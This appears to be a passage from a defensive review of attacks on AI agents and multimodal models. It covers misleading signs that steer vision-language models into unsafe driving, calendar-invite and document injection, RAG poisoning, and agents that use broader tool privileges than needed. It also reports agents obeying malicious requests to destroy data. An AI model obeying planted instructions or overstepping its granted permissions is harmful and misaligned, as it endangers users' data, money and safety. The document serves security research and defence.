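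Kim and Ghosh tried their method on a neural network that detects cars from camera and LiDAR data. They added random noise to one sensor at a time and recorded the lower of the two scores, where 100 is perfect. On easy cases, the new training raised this worst-case score from 47.4 to 71.7 and left the score on clean data almost unchanged. On moderately difficult cases, the worst-case score rose from 41.8 to 62.1, but the clean score fell from 72.7 to 67.1, so the abstract's claim that performance on clean data is preserved is too generous for these cases. Training with noise on both sensors at once raised the worst-case score on easy cases only to 61.5. This suggests that a model can learn to handle general noise and still depend too heavily on one source.

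Random noise is much milder than an attack. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested models with three sources against changes calculated to cause as much error as possible. One model used video frames, motion data and sound to recognise what a person was doing in a kitchen. The table compares its accuracy with that of their more robust version and a model that never received the corrupted source.

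| Corrupted source | Standard fusion | Robust fusion | Model without that source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 31.4% | not applicable |
| Video frames | 0.0% | 16.8% | 21.9% |
| Motion | 0.0% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
| Sound | 0.0% | 22.1% | 25.6% |

Two clean sources didn't outweigh one corrupted source, whichever source was corrupted. Without the sound, the model would have been right 25.6% of the time. With clean sound it was right 30.2% of the time, and with corrupted sound it was never right. Including the sound therefore improves accuracy only if it is corrupted less than about 15% of the time. For the video frames, the limit is about 27%.

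The robust version raises both limits above 60%. It includes a small network trained to detect which source is inconsistent with the other two, and it then largely ignores that source. On a driving task, this network identified the corrupted source more than 93% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did worse on the kitchen videos, where the sources share less information and so are less useful for checking one another.

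Robust training recovered most of the lost accuracy on the driving task too. The standard model's score for detecting cars fell from 93.5 to between 1.6 and 14.3 when the attacker corrupted one source, while the robust model scored between 85.1 and 89.8. On clean data, the robust model scored 90.6, about three points below the standard model. These results are impressive because the attacker knew exactly how the defence worked. But the researchers altered data files rather than real scenes, and they never corrupted more than one of the three sources at once.

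### Signs that robots can read

Some newer robots and vehicles use a language model that accepts images, so they can read text in their surroundings. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) misled such systems with printed or simulated signs, choosing the words and colours by repeated testing. The three tasks were finding a safe roof for a drone to land on, driving a car, and tracking a particular vehicle from the air. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted on images that hadn't been used to design the sign.

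| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5 8B, no sign | InternVL2.5 8B, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Tracking | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |

GPT-4o made fewer mistakes than the smaller InternVL model when there was no sign, but it was easier to mislead with one. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's better reading. The ability to read text thus gave the attacker a method that wouldn't work on a conventional object detector, which can't follow written directions.

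A repeat of the test used a small real vehicle with another vehicle parked in its path. GPT-4o told it to drive on in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a sign on the obstacle, and 93% with a sign beside it. GPT-4o's explanation mentioned that moving forward could cause a collision, but then used the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed. Including a harmless sign in some runs would have made the comparison stronger, though such a sign seems unlikely to make the vehicle drive into an obstacle.

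GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 are now old, and newer models may resist such signs better. The attacker also knew the developer's instructions to the model and could test signs on it in advance.

A robot can't simply ignore signs, since some of them keep it safe. A sign telling a car to turn might lead it around a roadblock or off a cliff. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, therefore tested seven models with both helpful and misleading text. The text appeared in images given to agents that edit pictures or handle household objects, and a sign counted as followed if it moved the agent's plan away from the user's request and towards the sign's. These are the results for five of the models, without a defence and with the one the researchers designed:

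| Model | Helpful signs followed, no defence | Misleading signs followed, no defence | Helpful signs followed, with defence | Misleading signs followed, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 8.0% | 99.0% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.3% | 5.5% | 100.0% | 0.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 11.5% | 98.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL 7B | 3.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% | 0.0% |

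In an experiment with only misleading signs, GPT-5 would have looked the most resistant to attack, but it ignored nearly all of the helpful signs too. It could read the text but didn't use it in its plans.

The defence splits the work between three agents. One reports any instructions in the image, another judges whether to follow them given the user's request, and a third makes the plan. With this defence, most models followed at least 90% of the helpful signs and very few of the misleading ones. But the judge has to work out a sign's purpose from the scene, so a sign designed to fool it might succeed more often than those in the test.

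GPT-4o followed only 8% of the misleading text in Chang and colleagues' tests, compared with 71% to 91% of the signs in Burbano and colleagues' tests. The tasks differ, and so does the effort put into the signs. Most of Chang and colleagues' signs were plain text that nobody had refined by trial and error. When the team tried several ways of making the text more persuasive in the picture-editing tests, its success rate rose from 7.8% to at most 28.7%.

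They also tested image changes that a person would hardly notice, which are closer to a traditional attack on a sensor. Changes calculated from the internals of one open model, Qwen2.5-VL, controlled that model's plans about 94% of the time, but the same images succeeded on GPT-4o in about 1% of cases or fewer. Readable text carries over between models much more easily, because any model that can read can interpret it.

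Agents that operate a computer from screenshots probably face the same difficulty, because the text on a web page and the buttons they need to press appear in the same image.

### Smart homes

A home assistant can turn misleading text into physical action even without a camera. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes tests in which a calendar invitation with planted text made Google's Gemini assistant open windows, start a boiler or turn on lights. The user had only asked about upcoming meetings and then thanked the assistant. The paper rates the harm as minor because the user can easily undo it, but that rating seems too low if a window opens while nobody is home.

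In principle, readings from other devices could help an assistant notice that something is wrong. *SmartBench* (2026) tested 13 language models on 4,400 examples of normal and abnormal device states, and most did poorly at telling them apart. The test included no attacker, so it doesn't measure resistance to spoofing. But an assistant that misses an ordinary fault is unlikely to catch a false reading that someone has made to look normal.

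### From readings to text

Much of this also applies to agents that read text. An agent gives more weight to some sources than others, much as a fusion system does with sensors. In Guo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 followed planted instructions far more often in a README file than in a code file. An attacker who knows this will target the README, just as one who knows a car's fusion weights will look first at the most heavily weighted sensor. The car's engineers may be able to read those weights from a formula, but an agent's developer has to find them by experiment and check them again for each new model.

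In both cases, extra sources also can't correct false information about things they don't cover. A camera can't correct a false distance. Similarly, a booking site can expose a false refund policy, but not a false claim that the lift will be repaired by Tuesday if only the hotel knows about the repair.

Kim and Ghosh's worst-case test would also suit agents. A developer could falsify each source in turn and record the worst result rather than the average, because an agent that does well on average may still fail whenever the hostile text is in its inbox.

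The comparison no longer holds when text gives an instruction. A false sensor reading, such as a wrong distance, makes the car's estimate of its surroundings wrong, but the car's goal is still to reach its destination safely. An instruction can change that goal. The vehicle in Burbano and colleagues' work had already recognised the obstacle and the risk of a collision, so another sensor confirming them would have added no information.

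The possible damage also has different limits. False LiDAR data can make a car brake or crash, but it can't make the car send an email. An attacker who plants text on a hotel page can try to make the travel assistant do anything it has permission to do, even if it's unrelated to hotels.

Adding honest sources also doesn't shrink the effect of an attacker's instruction. Suppose the travel assistant averages 20 ratings of a hotel, and an attacker changes one of them from five stars to one. The average falls by 0.2 stars, or by only 0.02 if there are 200 ratings. If the attacker instead uses the review to tell the assistant to forward the user's mail, and the assistant obeys, the other 19 reviews don't reduce the harm.

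## When extra sources outvote a false one

If the hostile review only makes a false claim, though, the other 19 reviews can reduce the harm. An assistant that has read 19 descriptions of a quiet hotel has good reason to doubt a twentieth that calls it noisy. This is the best argument against the idea that more context means more risk, because although each added source gives an attacker another way in, it can also make a false claim in any one source less convincing.

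### Counting votes

In the earlier choice between two hotels, an honest map site names the right one 80% of the time. Suppose the travel assistant checks three honest sites whose errors are independent and picks the hotel that most of them name. It picks the right hotel 89.6% of the time, because all three sites are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). With five such sites, it picks the right hotel 94.2% of the time.

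Now suppose an attacker controls one of the sites and always makes it name the wrong hotel. With three sites, the assistant is right only if both honest sites are, which has a probability of 0.8² = 64%. With five, at least three of the four honest sites must be right, which has a probability of 81.9%.

| Sites consulted | All honest | One false | Two false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 0% | not applicable |
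| 3 | 89.6% | 64.0% | 0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 81.9% | 51.2% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 90.1% | 73.7% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 94.4% | 85.2% |

With one false site among three, the vote is right 64% of the time, which is worse than the 80% the assistant would get from a single honest site. With one false site among five, the vote is right 81.9% of the time, which is slightly better. But the assistant doesn't know which sites are honest, so a fairer comparison is with picking one of the sites at random. A random pick is right 53.3% of the time with three sites (two-thirds of 80%) and 64% of the time with five, so the vote is more accurate in both cases.

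The number of false sites may also be unknown. Suppose an attacker controls each site with probability q, independently of the others. Each site then lists the right hotel with probability 0.8(1 − q). A vote beats a single site when that probability is above 50%, which requires q to be below 0.375. Trusting one site beat guessing below the same limit. At q = 0.1, one site is right 72% of the time, a vote of three 80.9% and a vote of five 86.2%. Above the limit, a vote does worse than a single site. At q = 0.5, one site is right 40% of the time and a vote of five only 31.7%. Condorcet described the same pattern in juries in 1785.

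To isolate the effect of attacks, suppose honest sites are always right and q is 1%. An assistant that consults one site has a 1% chance of reading a false one and therefore choosing the wrong hotel. If it consults three sites, its chance of reading at least one false one triples to about 3%. But it chooses wrongly only if two or more are false, and the probability of that is about 0.03%, less than a thirtieth of the risk with one site.

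A choice between two hotels is also the hardest case for a vote, because every mistake is a vote for the same wrong hotel. If there were dozens of hotels and no two wrong votes went to the same one, the right hotel could win with just two votes. A vote among five sites, one of them false, would then be right 97.3% of the time, compared with 81.9% for two hotels.

### How many false sensors are too many

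Control engineers have studied this problem in factories, power grids and waterworks, where a controller relies on sensors that an attacker may have falsified. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out exactly how many false sensors such a system can tolerate. They wanted to recover the system's state, meaning the quantities that describe it at a given moment, such as a car's position and speed. Their model is

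x(t+1) = A·x(t), and y(t) = C·x(t) + e(t).

Here x(t) is the state at time t, A describes how it changes from one moment to the next, and C describes what the sensors measure. The readings are y(t), and e(t) is whatever the attacker adds to them. The attacker can add any amount to the readings of up to q sensors, and the attacked sensors stay the same over time.

For any possible change z in the starting state, let S(z) be the number of sensors that would give a different reading at some point because of it. Fawzi and colleagues proved that some method can always recover the true state if and only if

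S(z) > 2q for every z other than zero.

For example, suppose only four sensors give different readings for a full water tank and an empty one, and an attacker can falsify any two of them. When the tank is full, the attacker makes sensors 1 and 2 read "empty". When it is empty, the attacker makes sensors 3 and 4 read "full". The controller can receive the same four readings in both cases, so no calculation can distinguish them. With a fifth such sensor, at least three of the five readings would always be correct.

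No change can affect more sensors than the system has, so no method can guarantee an accurate reconstruction of the state if q, the number of sensors that may be false, is half the total or more. But the theorem assumes that any state is possible. If a tank was full a minute ago and can't drain that fast, a controller that uses those facts may need fewer accurate sensors. An agent with relevant background knowledge has a similar advantage.

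An honest majority is necessary but may not be enough. In *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015) give the condition that the system must remain observable after any 2q sensors are removed, meaning that the remaining sensors' readings over time still determine the state.

A car on a straight road with three position sensors and one speed sensor can tolerate one false sensor. Removing any two sensors still leaves at least one position sensor, whose readings over time also give the speed. A car with two position sensors and two speed sensors also has four, but it can't tolerate even one false sensor, because removing both position sensors leaves no way to know where the car started. If its two position readings disagree, the speed sensors can't show which is right.

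The disagreement would still show that something was wrong. Detecting q false sensors requires more than q sensors that respond to each possible change, while correcting them requires more than 2q. Similarly, an assistant with two conflicting sources about a refund policy can't tell which one is false, but it can stop and ask the user.

Real sensors never agree exactly, so a controller also has to distinguish an attack from ordinary noise. Mishra and colleagues' method looks for a group of sensors whose readings, over a long enough period, fit the estimate calculated from those readings. With three sensors and one attacker, it looks for a consistent pair. Its estimate is about as accurate as one from the least informative group of honest sensors of that size. No method can guarantee better, because an attacker could make the most useful sensors report nothing.

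The search can be slow because 20 sensors, of which five may be false, form 15,504 possible groups of 15. Mishra and colleagues use a logic solver to rule out many of these groups at once. They also assume that the number of false sensors has a known limit and that the attacker never switches to different ones, but neither is assured for an agent that reads new web pages for every task.

For a single quantity, the median is a much simpler defence. Suppose three sensors measure the distance to the car ahead as 40, 41 and 42 metres, and an attacker changes the last reading to 1,000. The mean jumps from 41 to about 360 metres, but the median stays at 41. One false reading can move the mean by any amount if its size isn't limited. If fewer than half the readings are false, the median stays between the lowest and highest honest readings, because a median outside that range would have more than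 half of all the readings on one side of it. An attacker can still move the median within that range, so it protects against large errors better than small ones.

### More documents in one context

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system selects a set number of documents and puts them all into a language model's context, and the model writes an answer. An attacker who plants false documents in the collection hopes the search will select them. Retrieving more documents might then protect the user by adding accurate ones, although the model doesn't take a median of the documents it reads.

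Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested seven published attacks on a system that retrieved either five or ten documents. Each attack planted five documents per question. With Llama 3 8B as the model, they succeeded at these rates:

| Attack | Five documents retrieved | Ten documents retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87% | 75% |
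| PoisonedRAG, knowing the search model's internals | 84% | 54% |
| PoisonedRAG, without that knowledge | 74% | 67% |
| AdvDecoding | 49% | 38% |
| CorpusPoison | 41% | 23% |
| ContentPoison | 36% | 44% |
| GARAG | 7% | 6% |

Six of the seven attacks succeeded less often with ten retrieved documents, and the average success rate fell from 54% to 44%. The same six also did worse in a second test with reworded questions, where the average fell from 49% to 42%. The paper concludes that retrieving more documents had no substantial effect, but this understates its results.

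ContentPoison was the only attack that worked better when the system retrieved more documents. Its planted documents ranked poorly in the search, so a larger search brought in more of them, along with more honest ones. The retrieval scores imply that, on average, about 2.3 planted documents reached the model when the system retrieved five documents, and 3.3 when it retrieved ten.

For the four most successful attacks, nearly all the documents were planted when the model read five, and half were planted when it read ten. Fawzi and colleagues' theorem implies that even half is too many for any guarantee. The experiment shows that some genuine documents are better than almost none, but it doesn't test these four attacks against a clear majority of genuine documents.

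Other results point the same way, with exceptions. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *DisarmRAG*, found that attacks generally succeeded less often as the system retrieved more documents. Their own attack also tampered with the search system so that it delivered a planted instruction along with the false documents. Extra documents could dilute the false claims but couldn't keep the instruction out. When the system retrieved twice as many documents as the attacker had planted, the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time on GPT-4o mini and 60% of the time on Qwen-Max.

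In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range, from five to 100 documents, with only one planted document per question. As the number of documents grew, the success rate changed differently for each of the three attacks they compared. They ran each test once, and the model may have cut off some of the longest inputs.

The test collections also made it hard for genuine documents to outweigh planted ones. For 100 questions from Natural Questions, a standard test set, the collection held only 115 to 127 genuine passages, so a false document usually competed with about one genuine passage that had the right answer. The collection also held the 100 planted documents, so a search that returned 100 results returned almost half the collection. Most of the extra documents were about other questions and couldn't contradict the false answer. The attack's headline success rates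 of 61% to 91%, with five documents retrieved, therefore don't show that one false document can outweigh a majority that give the right answer.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, suggest that an attacker who plants few documents will evade their detector more easily but succeed less often. They argue for this claim but do not measure it. It is plausible for attacks that rely on many documents, but less plausible for one designed to succeed with a single document.

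### Too few voters

Even a large set of search results may contain few relevant documents that could outvote a false one. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) took 50 questions from Natural Questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge which of the top five search results for each question were relevant. The results included no planted documents. Most questions had fewer than three relevant documents, and only a few had as many as four.

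An irrelevant document can't outvote a false one. If two of five search results give the right answer and the other three don't address the question, one planted document loses by two votes to one, two produce a tie, and three win. The search may also drop a genuine document to make room for a planted one. The sample is small and only one model judged it, but it suggests that an agent should count the sources that address its question, not all the pages it has opened.

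Zhang and colleagues also showed that an attacker can succeed by planting a single false document, even when the search returns several correct ones. Earlier attacks typically had to plant more documents than the number of correct ones returned. The new attack's document is written to discredit the correct ones. In a majority vote it would count only once, but a model that reads all the documents together may believe its claims and ignore the correct documents.

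A model's own knowledge can serve as another source. In Dai and colleagues' tests, the average success rate of earlier attacks fell from 82.3% to 22.3% when the model was given common developer instructions, such as to check the documents and draw on real-world knowledge. This effect was much larger than any from doubling the number of documents. An attacker who edits a web page can't change what a model has already learned. But this knowledge helps only with facts that were settled before training ended, which excludes tonight's room prices and most of what the travel assistant needs to look up.

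Several attackers may also compete over the same question. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that this usually made each one less successful. When AdvDecoding and CorpusPoison promoted different false answers to Llama 3 8B, AdvDecoding's success rate fell from 49% to 40% and CorpusPoison's fell from 41% to 24%. The user may not have benefited, though, because one false answer could replace the other. An answer that mentioned both counted as a success for both attackers, so the share of answers containing at least one of the false claims was between 40% and 64%.

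### Reading each document separately

A model that reads ten documents in one context is in effect a single voter, and one hostile document can change its whole answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed a defence called RobustRAG that creates separate voters. It works in three steps:

1. Divide the retrieved passages into groups, with no passage in more than one group.
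2. Have the model answer the question from each group separately.
3. Combine the answers by a rule that a few false ones can't overturn.

They call this approach isolate-then-aggregate. One version compares keywords across the answers, and another combines the model's predictions as it writes the final answer.

A planted passage can alter only the answer from its own group. It can't discredit passages in other groups, because the model processes each group separately. Even if the model obeys an instruction in the planted passage, the result is one bad answer among several, so the defence doesn't depend on detecting the attack.

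This is what makes a mathematical guarantee possible. In a simple vote, suppose the right answer has v votes, the most popular wrong answer has w, and the attacker can change m votes. The worst the attacker can do is turn m right votes into wrong ones, leaving v − m against w + m. The right answer still wins if

v − w > 2m.

Suppose the model reads ten passages separately. Six lead to the right answer, one leads to a wrong answer, and three don't contain an answer, so the right answer leads by five votes. Changing a passage can move a vote from the right answer to the wrong one, which reduces the lead by two. The right answer therefore survives any two changes, but three can overturn it. The factor of 2 in Fawzi and colleagues' theorem arises for much the same reason.

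If only two passages support the right answer and the others don't contain an answer, replacing one of the two with a passage that supports a wrong answer can produce a tie. By Zhang and colleagues' count, this may be common. A simple vote might then offer no guarantee against a single planted passage, however carefully the system separates its readers.

RobustRAG's rules for combining text are more elaborate than a simple vote, but its guarantee is of the same kind. For certain questions in their test sets, Xiang and colleagues can prove that the quality of the answer won't fall below a given level, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works and can write anything in a limited number of passages. The guarantee covers only those questions and that number of malicious passages, so *RAGSentinel* (2026), which proposes a later defence, overstates it by describing it as proof that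 accurate responses are always returned.

The guarantee also requires enough genuine passages from which the model can answer correctly. If those passages are out of date or the model misreads them, separating them won't help. Proving that an answer will be good requires knowing the right answer, as researchers do for a test set. A system answering a new question may be able to prove that a few planted passages can't change its answer, but not that the answer is correct.

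Reading sources separately can make answers less accurate even when nobody attacks. Suppose one page gives the time of the last train from the airport and another gives the time the flight lands. An assistant that reads them separately can't work out whether the traveller will miss the train. Larger groups make it more likely that related facts appear together, but a planted passage can then spoil a larger share of the votes. If 12 passages would otherwise all support the right answer, a simple vote still gives that answer with up to five false votes when each passage is its own group, but with only one when the passages are in four groups of three.

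Reading the passages separately also takes more model calls, 12 instead of one in this example. It depends on the model abstaining when a passage doesn't contain the answer. If only two passages out of ten are relevant and the model gives the same wrong answer for three of the others, that answer wins the vote even without an attack.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested RobustRAG in a setting where its guarantee doesn't apply, with five planted documents that could fill all five places. It lowered the success rate of four attacks but raised that of the other three, so the average fell only from 54% to 52%. This is about what the theory predicts, since a vote can't correct a set of documents that are mostly false. In the same tests, another defence, TrustRAG, brought the average down to 22%. It groups similar documents and filters out suspicious ones before the model answers, so it doesn't need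 most of the documents to be genuine. But it did little against the GASLITE attack, which still succeeded 80% of the time.

*PRA-RAG* (2026), a later defence, draws several overlapping sets of three texts from the eight that the search returns and combines numerical representations of them. By default, one of the eight texts is planted (20%, rounded down). That leaves 35 of the 56 possible sets clean, but with two planted texts, only 20 would be clean. A method that needs most of its sets to be clean would therefore tolerate one planted text but not two. Success at the default setting may be weak evidence that such a defence would withstand an attacker who plants several.

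### What a vote needs

Extra sources protect an agent from a false one when the sources are independent, most of the sources that address the question are honest, their answers can be compared, and no single source can take over the model that combines them. Real sources often fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

Sources that copy one another aren't independent. If three booking sites take their refund terms from the hotel, a false policy appears on all three, and consulting them is no better than consulting the hotel alone. An attacker can also create sources. The Pravda network's roughly 150 sites might look like a broad consensus to an agent that counts pages. Counting owners would give a better estimate of the number of independent sources, though owners can be hard to identify.

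Agreement among documents can be a sign that an attacker planted them, which makes it harder to use as evidence. TRACE, the detector from Chen, Chen and colleagues' paper, looks for words that strongly influence the model's answer and recur across several retrieved documents. It wrongly flagged 13% of ordinary sets of honest documents. On 17 sets in which at least three honest documents supported the right answer, tested with three models, it wrongly flagged 39%. That sample is small, but such a detector can be expected to have this problem, because agreement can come from honest sources describing the same facts as well as from one attacker writing several documents.

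An honest majority of sources is easier to arrange in a closed system than on the open web. A factory can install five sensors and protect each one separately, so an attacker has to compromise them one by one. On the web, an attacker who has made one false page may be able to add a second with almost no extra effort. Consulting more pages helps only if adding false pages is harder for attackers than consulting honest ones is for the agent.

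The sources also have to answer the same question. The assistant can take the majority answer from three map sites on which hotel is closer. But if one booking site lists a room at €80 without breakfast and another lists it at €95 with breakfast, the difference doesn't show that either price is wrong. For much of what the assistant reads, no other source gives a comparable answer, just as the camera gave no distance reading to compare with a false one from LiDAR.

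A shared reader is the hardest problem for an agent, because all its sources normally enter one context. When 1% of sites were hostile and gave only false answers, reading three sites instead of one cut the chance of deception from 1% to 0.03%. Suppose hostile sites instead carry an instruction to forward the user's mail, and the agent obeys one in ten such instructions that it reads. Reading three sites instead of one then raises the chance that it forwards the mail from 0.1% to 0.3%, because a single hostile site can be enough. Separate readers can reduce this danger too, but an agent that takes actions needs more than a vote on the answer to a question.

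## Limiting what a misled agent can do

If the travel assistant obeys an instruction to forward the user's mail, the damage depends on which messages it can open and where it can send them. The developer decides both, and can do so without knowing which page will be hostile. Developers therefore control damage more directly than the other two factors in expected harm.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

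*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists least privilege among its design principles for secure systems. Under this principle, every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job, mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors. The principle applies even to programs that aren't malicious, so it suits an agent that usually does what its user wants but can be misled.

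To arrange the trip to Lisbon, the assistant needs to read the messages about the conference, check three days of the calendar, and pay for one flight and one hotel within the €900 budget. If the developer connects the user's email and bank accounts, the assistant may be able to read, send and delete all the mail and spend all the money. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining which actions it is authorised to take there.

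*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes what can go wrong when a program has more authority than the person it is working for. A company that rented out computer time had a compiler that let customers name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics, so it had permission to write to the system directory that held them. According to a summary from EPFL, the same directory held the billing records. A customer who had no right to change the billing file named it as the place for the debugging output, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite it.

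The travel assistant is the same kind of deputy. The owner of a hotel page can't open the user's mailbox, but the assistant can. If text on the page leads the assistant to forward a message, the email service receives a valid request from an authorised program.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a particular object. With capabilities, the customer would have had to give the compiler a ticket for the debugging file, and had none for the billing file. The compiler received the customer's file name separately from its own instructions, so it could have kept the customer's authority separate from its own. This remedy is harder to apply to agents because they can't reliably keep the two apart, so the software around the model has to hold the tickets. For example, it can let the payment tool pay only a hotel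 the user has chosen.

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) lists excessive privilege and the confused deputy as separate threats. Removing unneeded privileges doesn't fully solve the second problem, because the agent can still misuse the privileges it needs. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* describes a similar problem in multi-agent systems.

### Combinations to avoid

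In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against giving an agent three things at once: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Hostile text can then make the agent find private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's warning. It recommends that, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

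- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three properties, a person or some other reliable check should approve the agent's actions. Meta's rule covers more than theft, because an agent that can delete files or make payments has the third property even if it can't send a message.

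One of Meta's examples is a travel assistant that searches the web and holds the user's private information, so Meta restricts what it can do. The user must confirm every booking or payment. The assistant may open only web addresses supplied by trusted sources, not ones it has composed itself, because a web address can carry private data to whoever runs the site.

The rule still allows an agent to read untrusted content and act on it, as long as the agent has no access to anything sensitive. An attacker could make such an agent fill in forms or send spam. Meta says the rule is meant to prevent the most serious consequences of injection, and that developers should apply least privilege as well.

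### Why a harmless source can raise the risk

Suppose the travel assistant reads hotel pages and can send requests to outside sites, but has no private data. As before, it encounters a hostile page on one trip in 1,000 and obeys it one time in ten. With nothing to steal, the average loss is a wasted €5. The developer then considers adding another travel site with the same risk of hostile text, or a folder of passport scans that only the user can edit. These invented figures compare the choices:

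| What the developer adds | Chance per trip that the assistant obeys hostile text | Loss when it does | Expected loss per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 10,000 | €5 | 0.05 cents |
| Another travel site | 2 in 10,000 | €5 | 0.1 cents |
| The passport folder | 1 in 10,000 | €2,000 | 20 cents |
| Both | 2 in 10,000 | €2,000 | 40 cents |

Adding the passport folder raises the expected loss 400-fold, even though nobody can attack the assistant through it, because it makes every hostile hotel page more dangerous. Adding another site that strangers can write to only doubles the expected loss. To estimate the risk from one source, a developer therefore has to know what else the agent can reach. Manadhata and colleagues' measure weights each entry point separately, so it will not account for this.

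A read-only tool can also complete the combination. An assistant that holds passport scans but can't go online has one of Willison's three ingredients. Giving it a web reader adds the other two, because the reader brings in strangers' text and sends requests to their sites.

Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* (2026) describes a less obvious case in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, whose agents could email the user's own inbox without approval. Those emails could contain images stored on outside sites, and displaying the images could leak data. A single tool for the code-hosting site GitHub had all three ingredients, since it could read public comments from strangers, open private code, and publish changes.

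The number of sources still matters because each new one could complete a dangerous combination. But an agent with 50 public sources and no private data may be much safer than one that can read a single inbox and send mail.

Willison thinks the ability to send data out is the easiest ingredient to remove without making an agent much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which became available in June 2026, does this by limiting outbound requests, though hostile text can still reach the model and distort its answers. Closing every outbound route is difficult. Anthropic had restricted which web addresses its Claude assistant could open, but Ayush Paul found that Claude could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. A test site obtained a user's name, home city and employer this way. Anthropic has since removed Claude's ability to follow such links.

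### Agents with broad authority

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, gave agents 122 working tools for cloud servers, databases, files, email and other services. A language model wrote 100 ordinary requests, which needed an average of 5.67 tools each, and 50 malicious ones. The malicious requests aimed to steal or destroy data, disrupt servers, tamper with the user's work, or use up resources. Each model faced 500 attacks in each of two modes. In one, the agent chose each step after seeing the last result. In the other, it wrote a complete plan first. The attacks succeeded at these rates:

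| Model | Step by step | Plan first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

These rates are far higher than in most other studies, such as LivePI, where no model's total exceeded 29.6%. Several features of the study probably contributed:

- The agents had no defences beyond the models' own training.
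- A language model had rewritten each malicious request to fit its setting and give a plausible reason.
- The test software inserted the hostile text into the run, so the agent was very likely to read it.
- Some of the actions were mild, such as mislabelling an unfinished task, and attacks of this type had the highest success rate in most cases.

The paper also doesn't define success, so attempted actions may have counted along with completed ones. The wording and the scoring may explain most of the gap, but confirming this would require repeating the test with a common scoring method.

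In the study, attacks that aimed to destroy data succeeded at least 72% of the time with every model and mode, even though some models hesitated before actions they recognised as irreversible. This suggests that a developer shouldn't rely on a model to refuse when its tools can delete a database. The study never narrowed the agents' permissions, so it doesn't measure how much least privilege would help.

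### Stronger tools than the task needs

An agent with broad authority might still do little harm if it always chose the weakest tool that would do the job. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether 11 models do this, with no attacker involved. Each of 544 scenarios offered three tools with narrow permissions and three with broad ones, and any of the six could complete the task. To answer a question about the user's calendar, for example, an agent might choose between a tool that reads only the calendar and one that can also open email and files. Some calls to the narrow tools failed with temporary errors, such as a lost connection, which broader permissions wouldn't fix.

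Six of the models used a broad tool in more than 30% of scenarios when there was still a narrow one they hadn't tried. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and under 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models were especially likely to choose tools that gave them administrator rights or skipped safety checks.

Agents chose broad tools much more often after errors. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in only five scenarios, but it switched to one in 13 more after one narrow tool failed and in another 35 after two failed. A careful person might also try something different after two failures, so the total probably overstates how recklessly the better models behave. But an attacker who can make a narrow tool fail might be able to push an agent towards a stronger one.

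Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. It cut the harmful-behaviour score of Qwen2.5-7B from 41.9% to 6.7% on another test, but the model's use of unnecessarily broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at this habit worked better. It cut the share of scenarios in which Qwen3-8B chose a broad tool from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no loss of general ability. Removing the broad tools would have prevented all of these choices, and the narrow tools could still have done every task.

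### Hiding tools until they are authorised

Removing a tool is harder when the agent will need it later. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose showing the model a risky tool only when it is both needed and authorised. Their method, risk-aware causal gating, relies on a description of each tool that lists what it requires, what it produces, how risky it is, and what must be confirmed before its use. At each step, the software does the following:

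1. It finds the cheapest sequence of tools that leads to the goal, with a penalty for risky ones.
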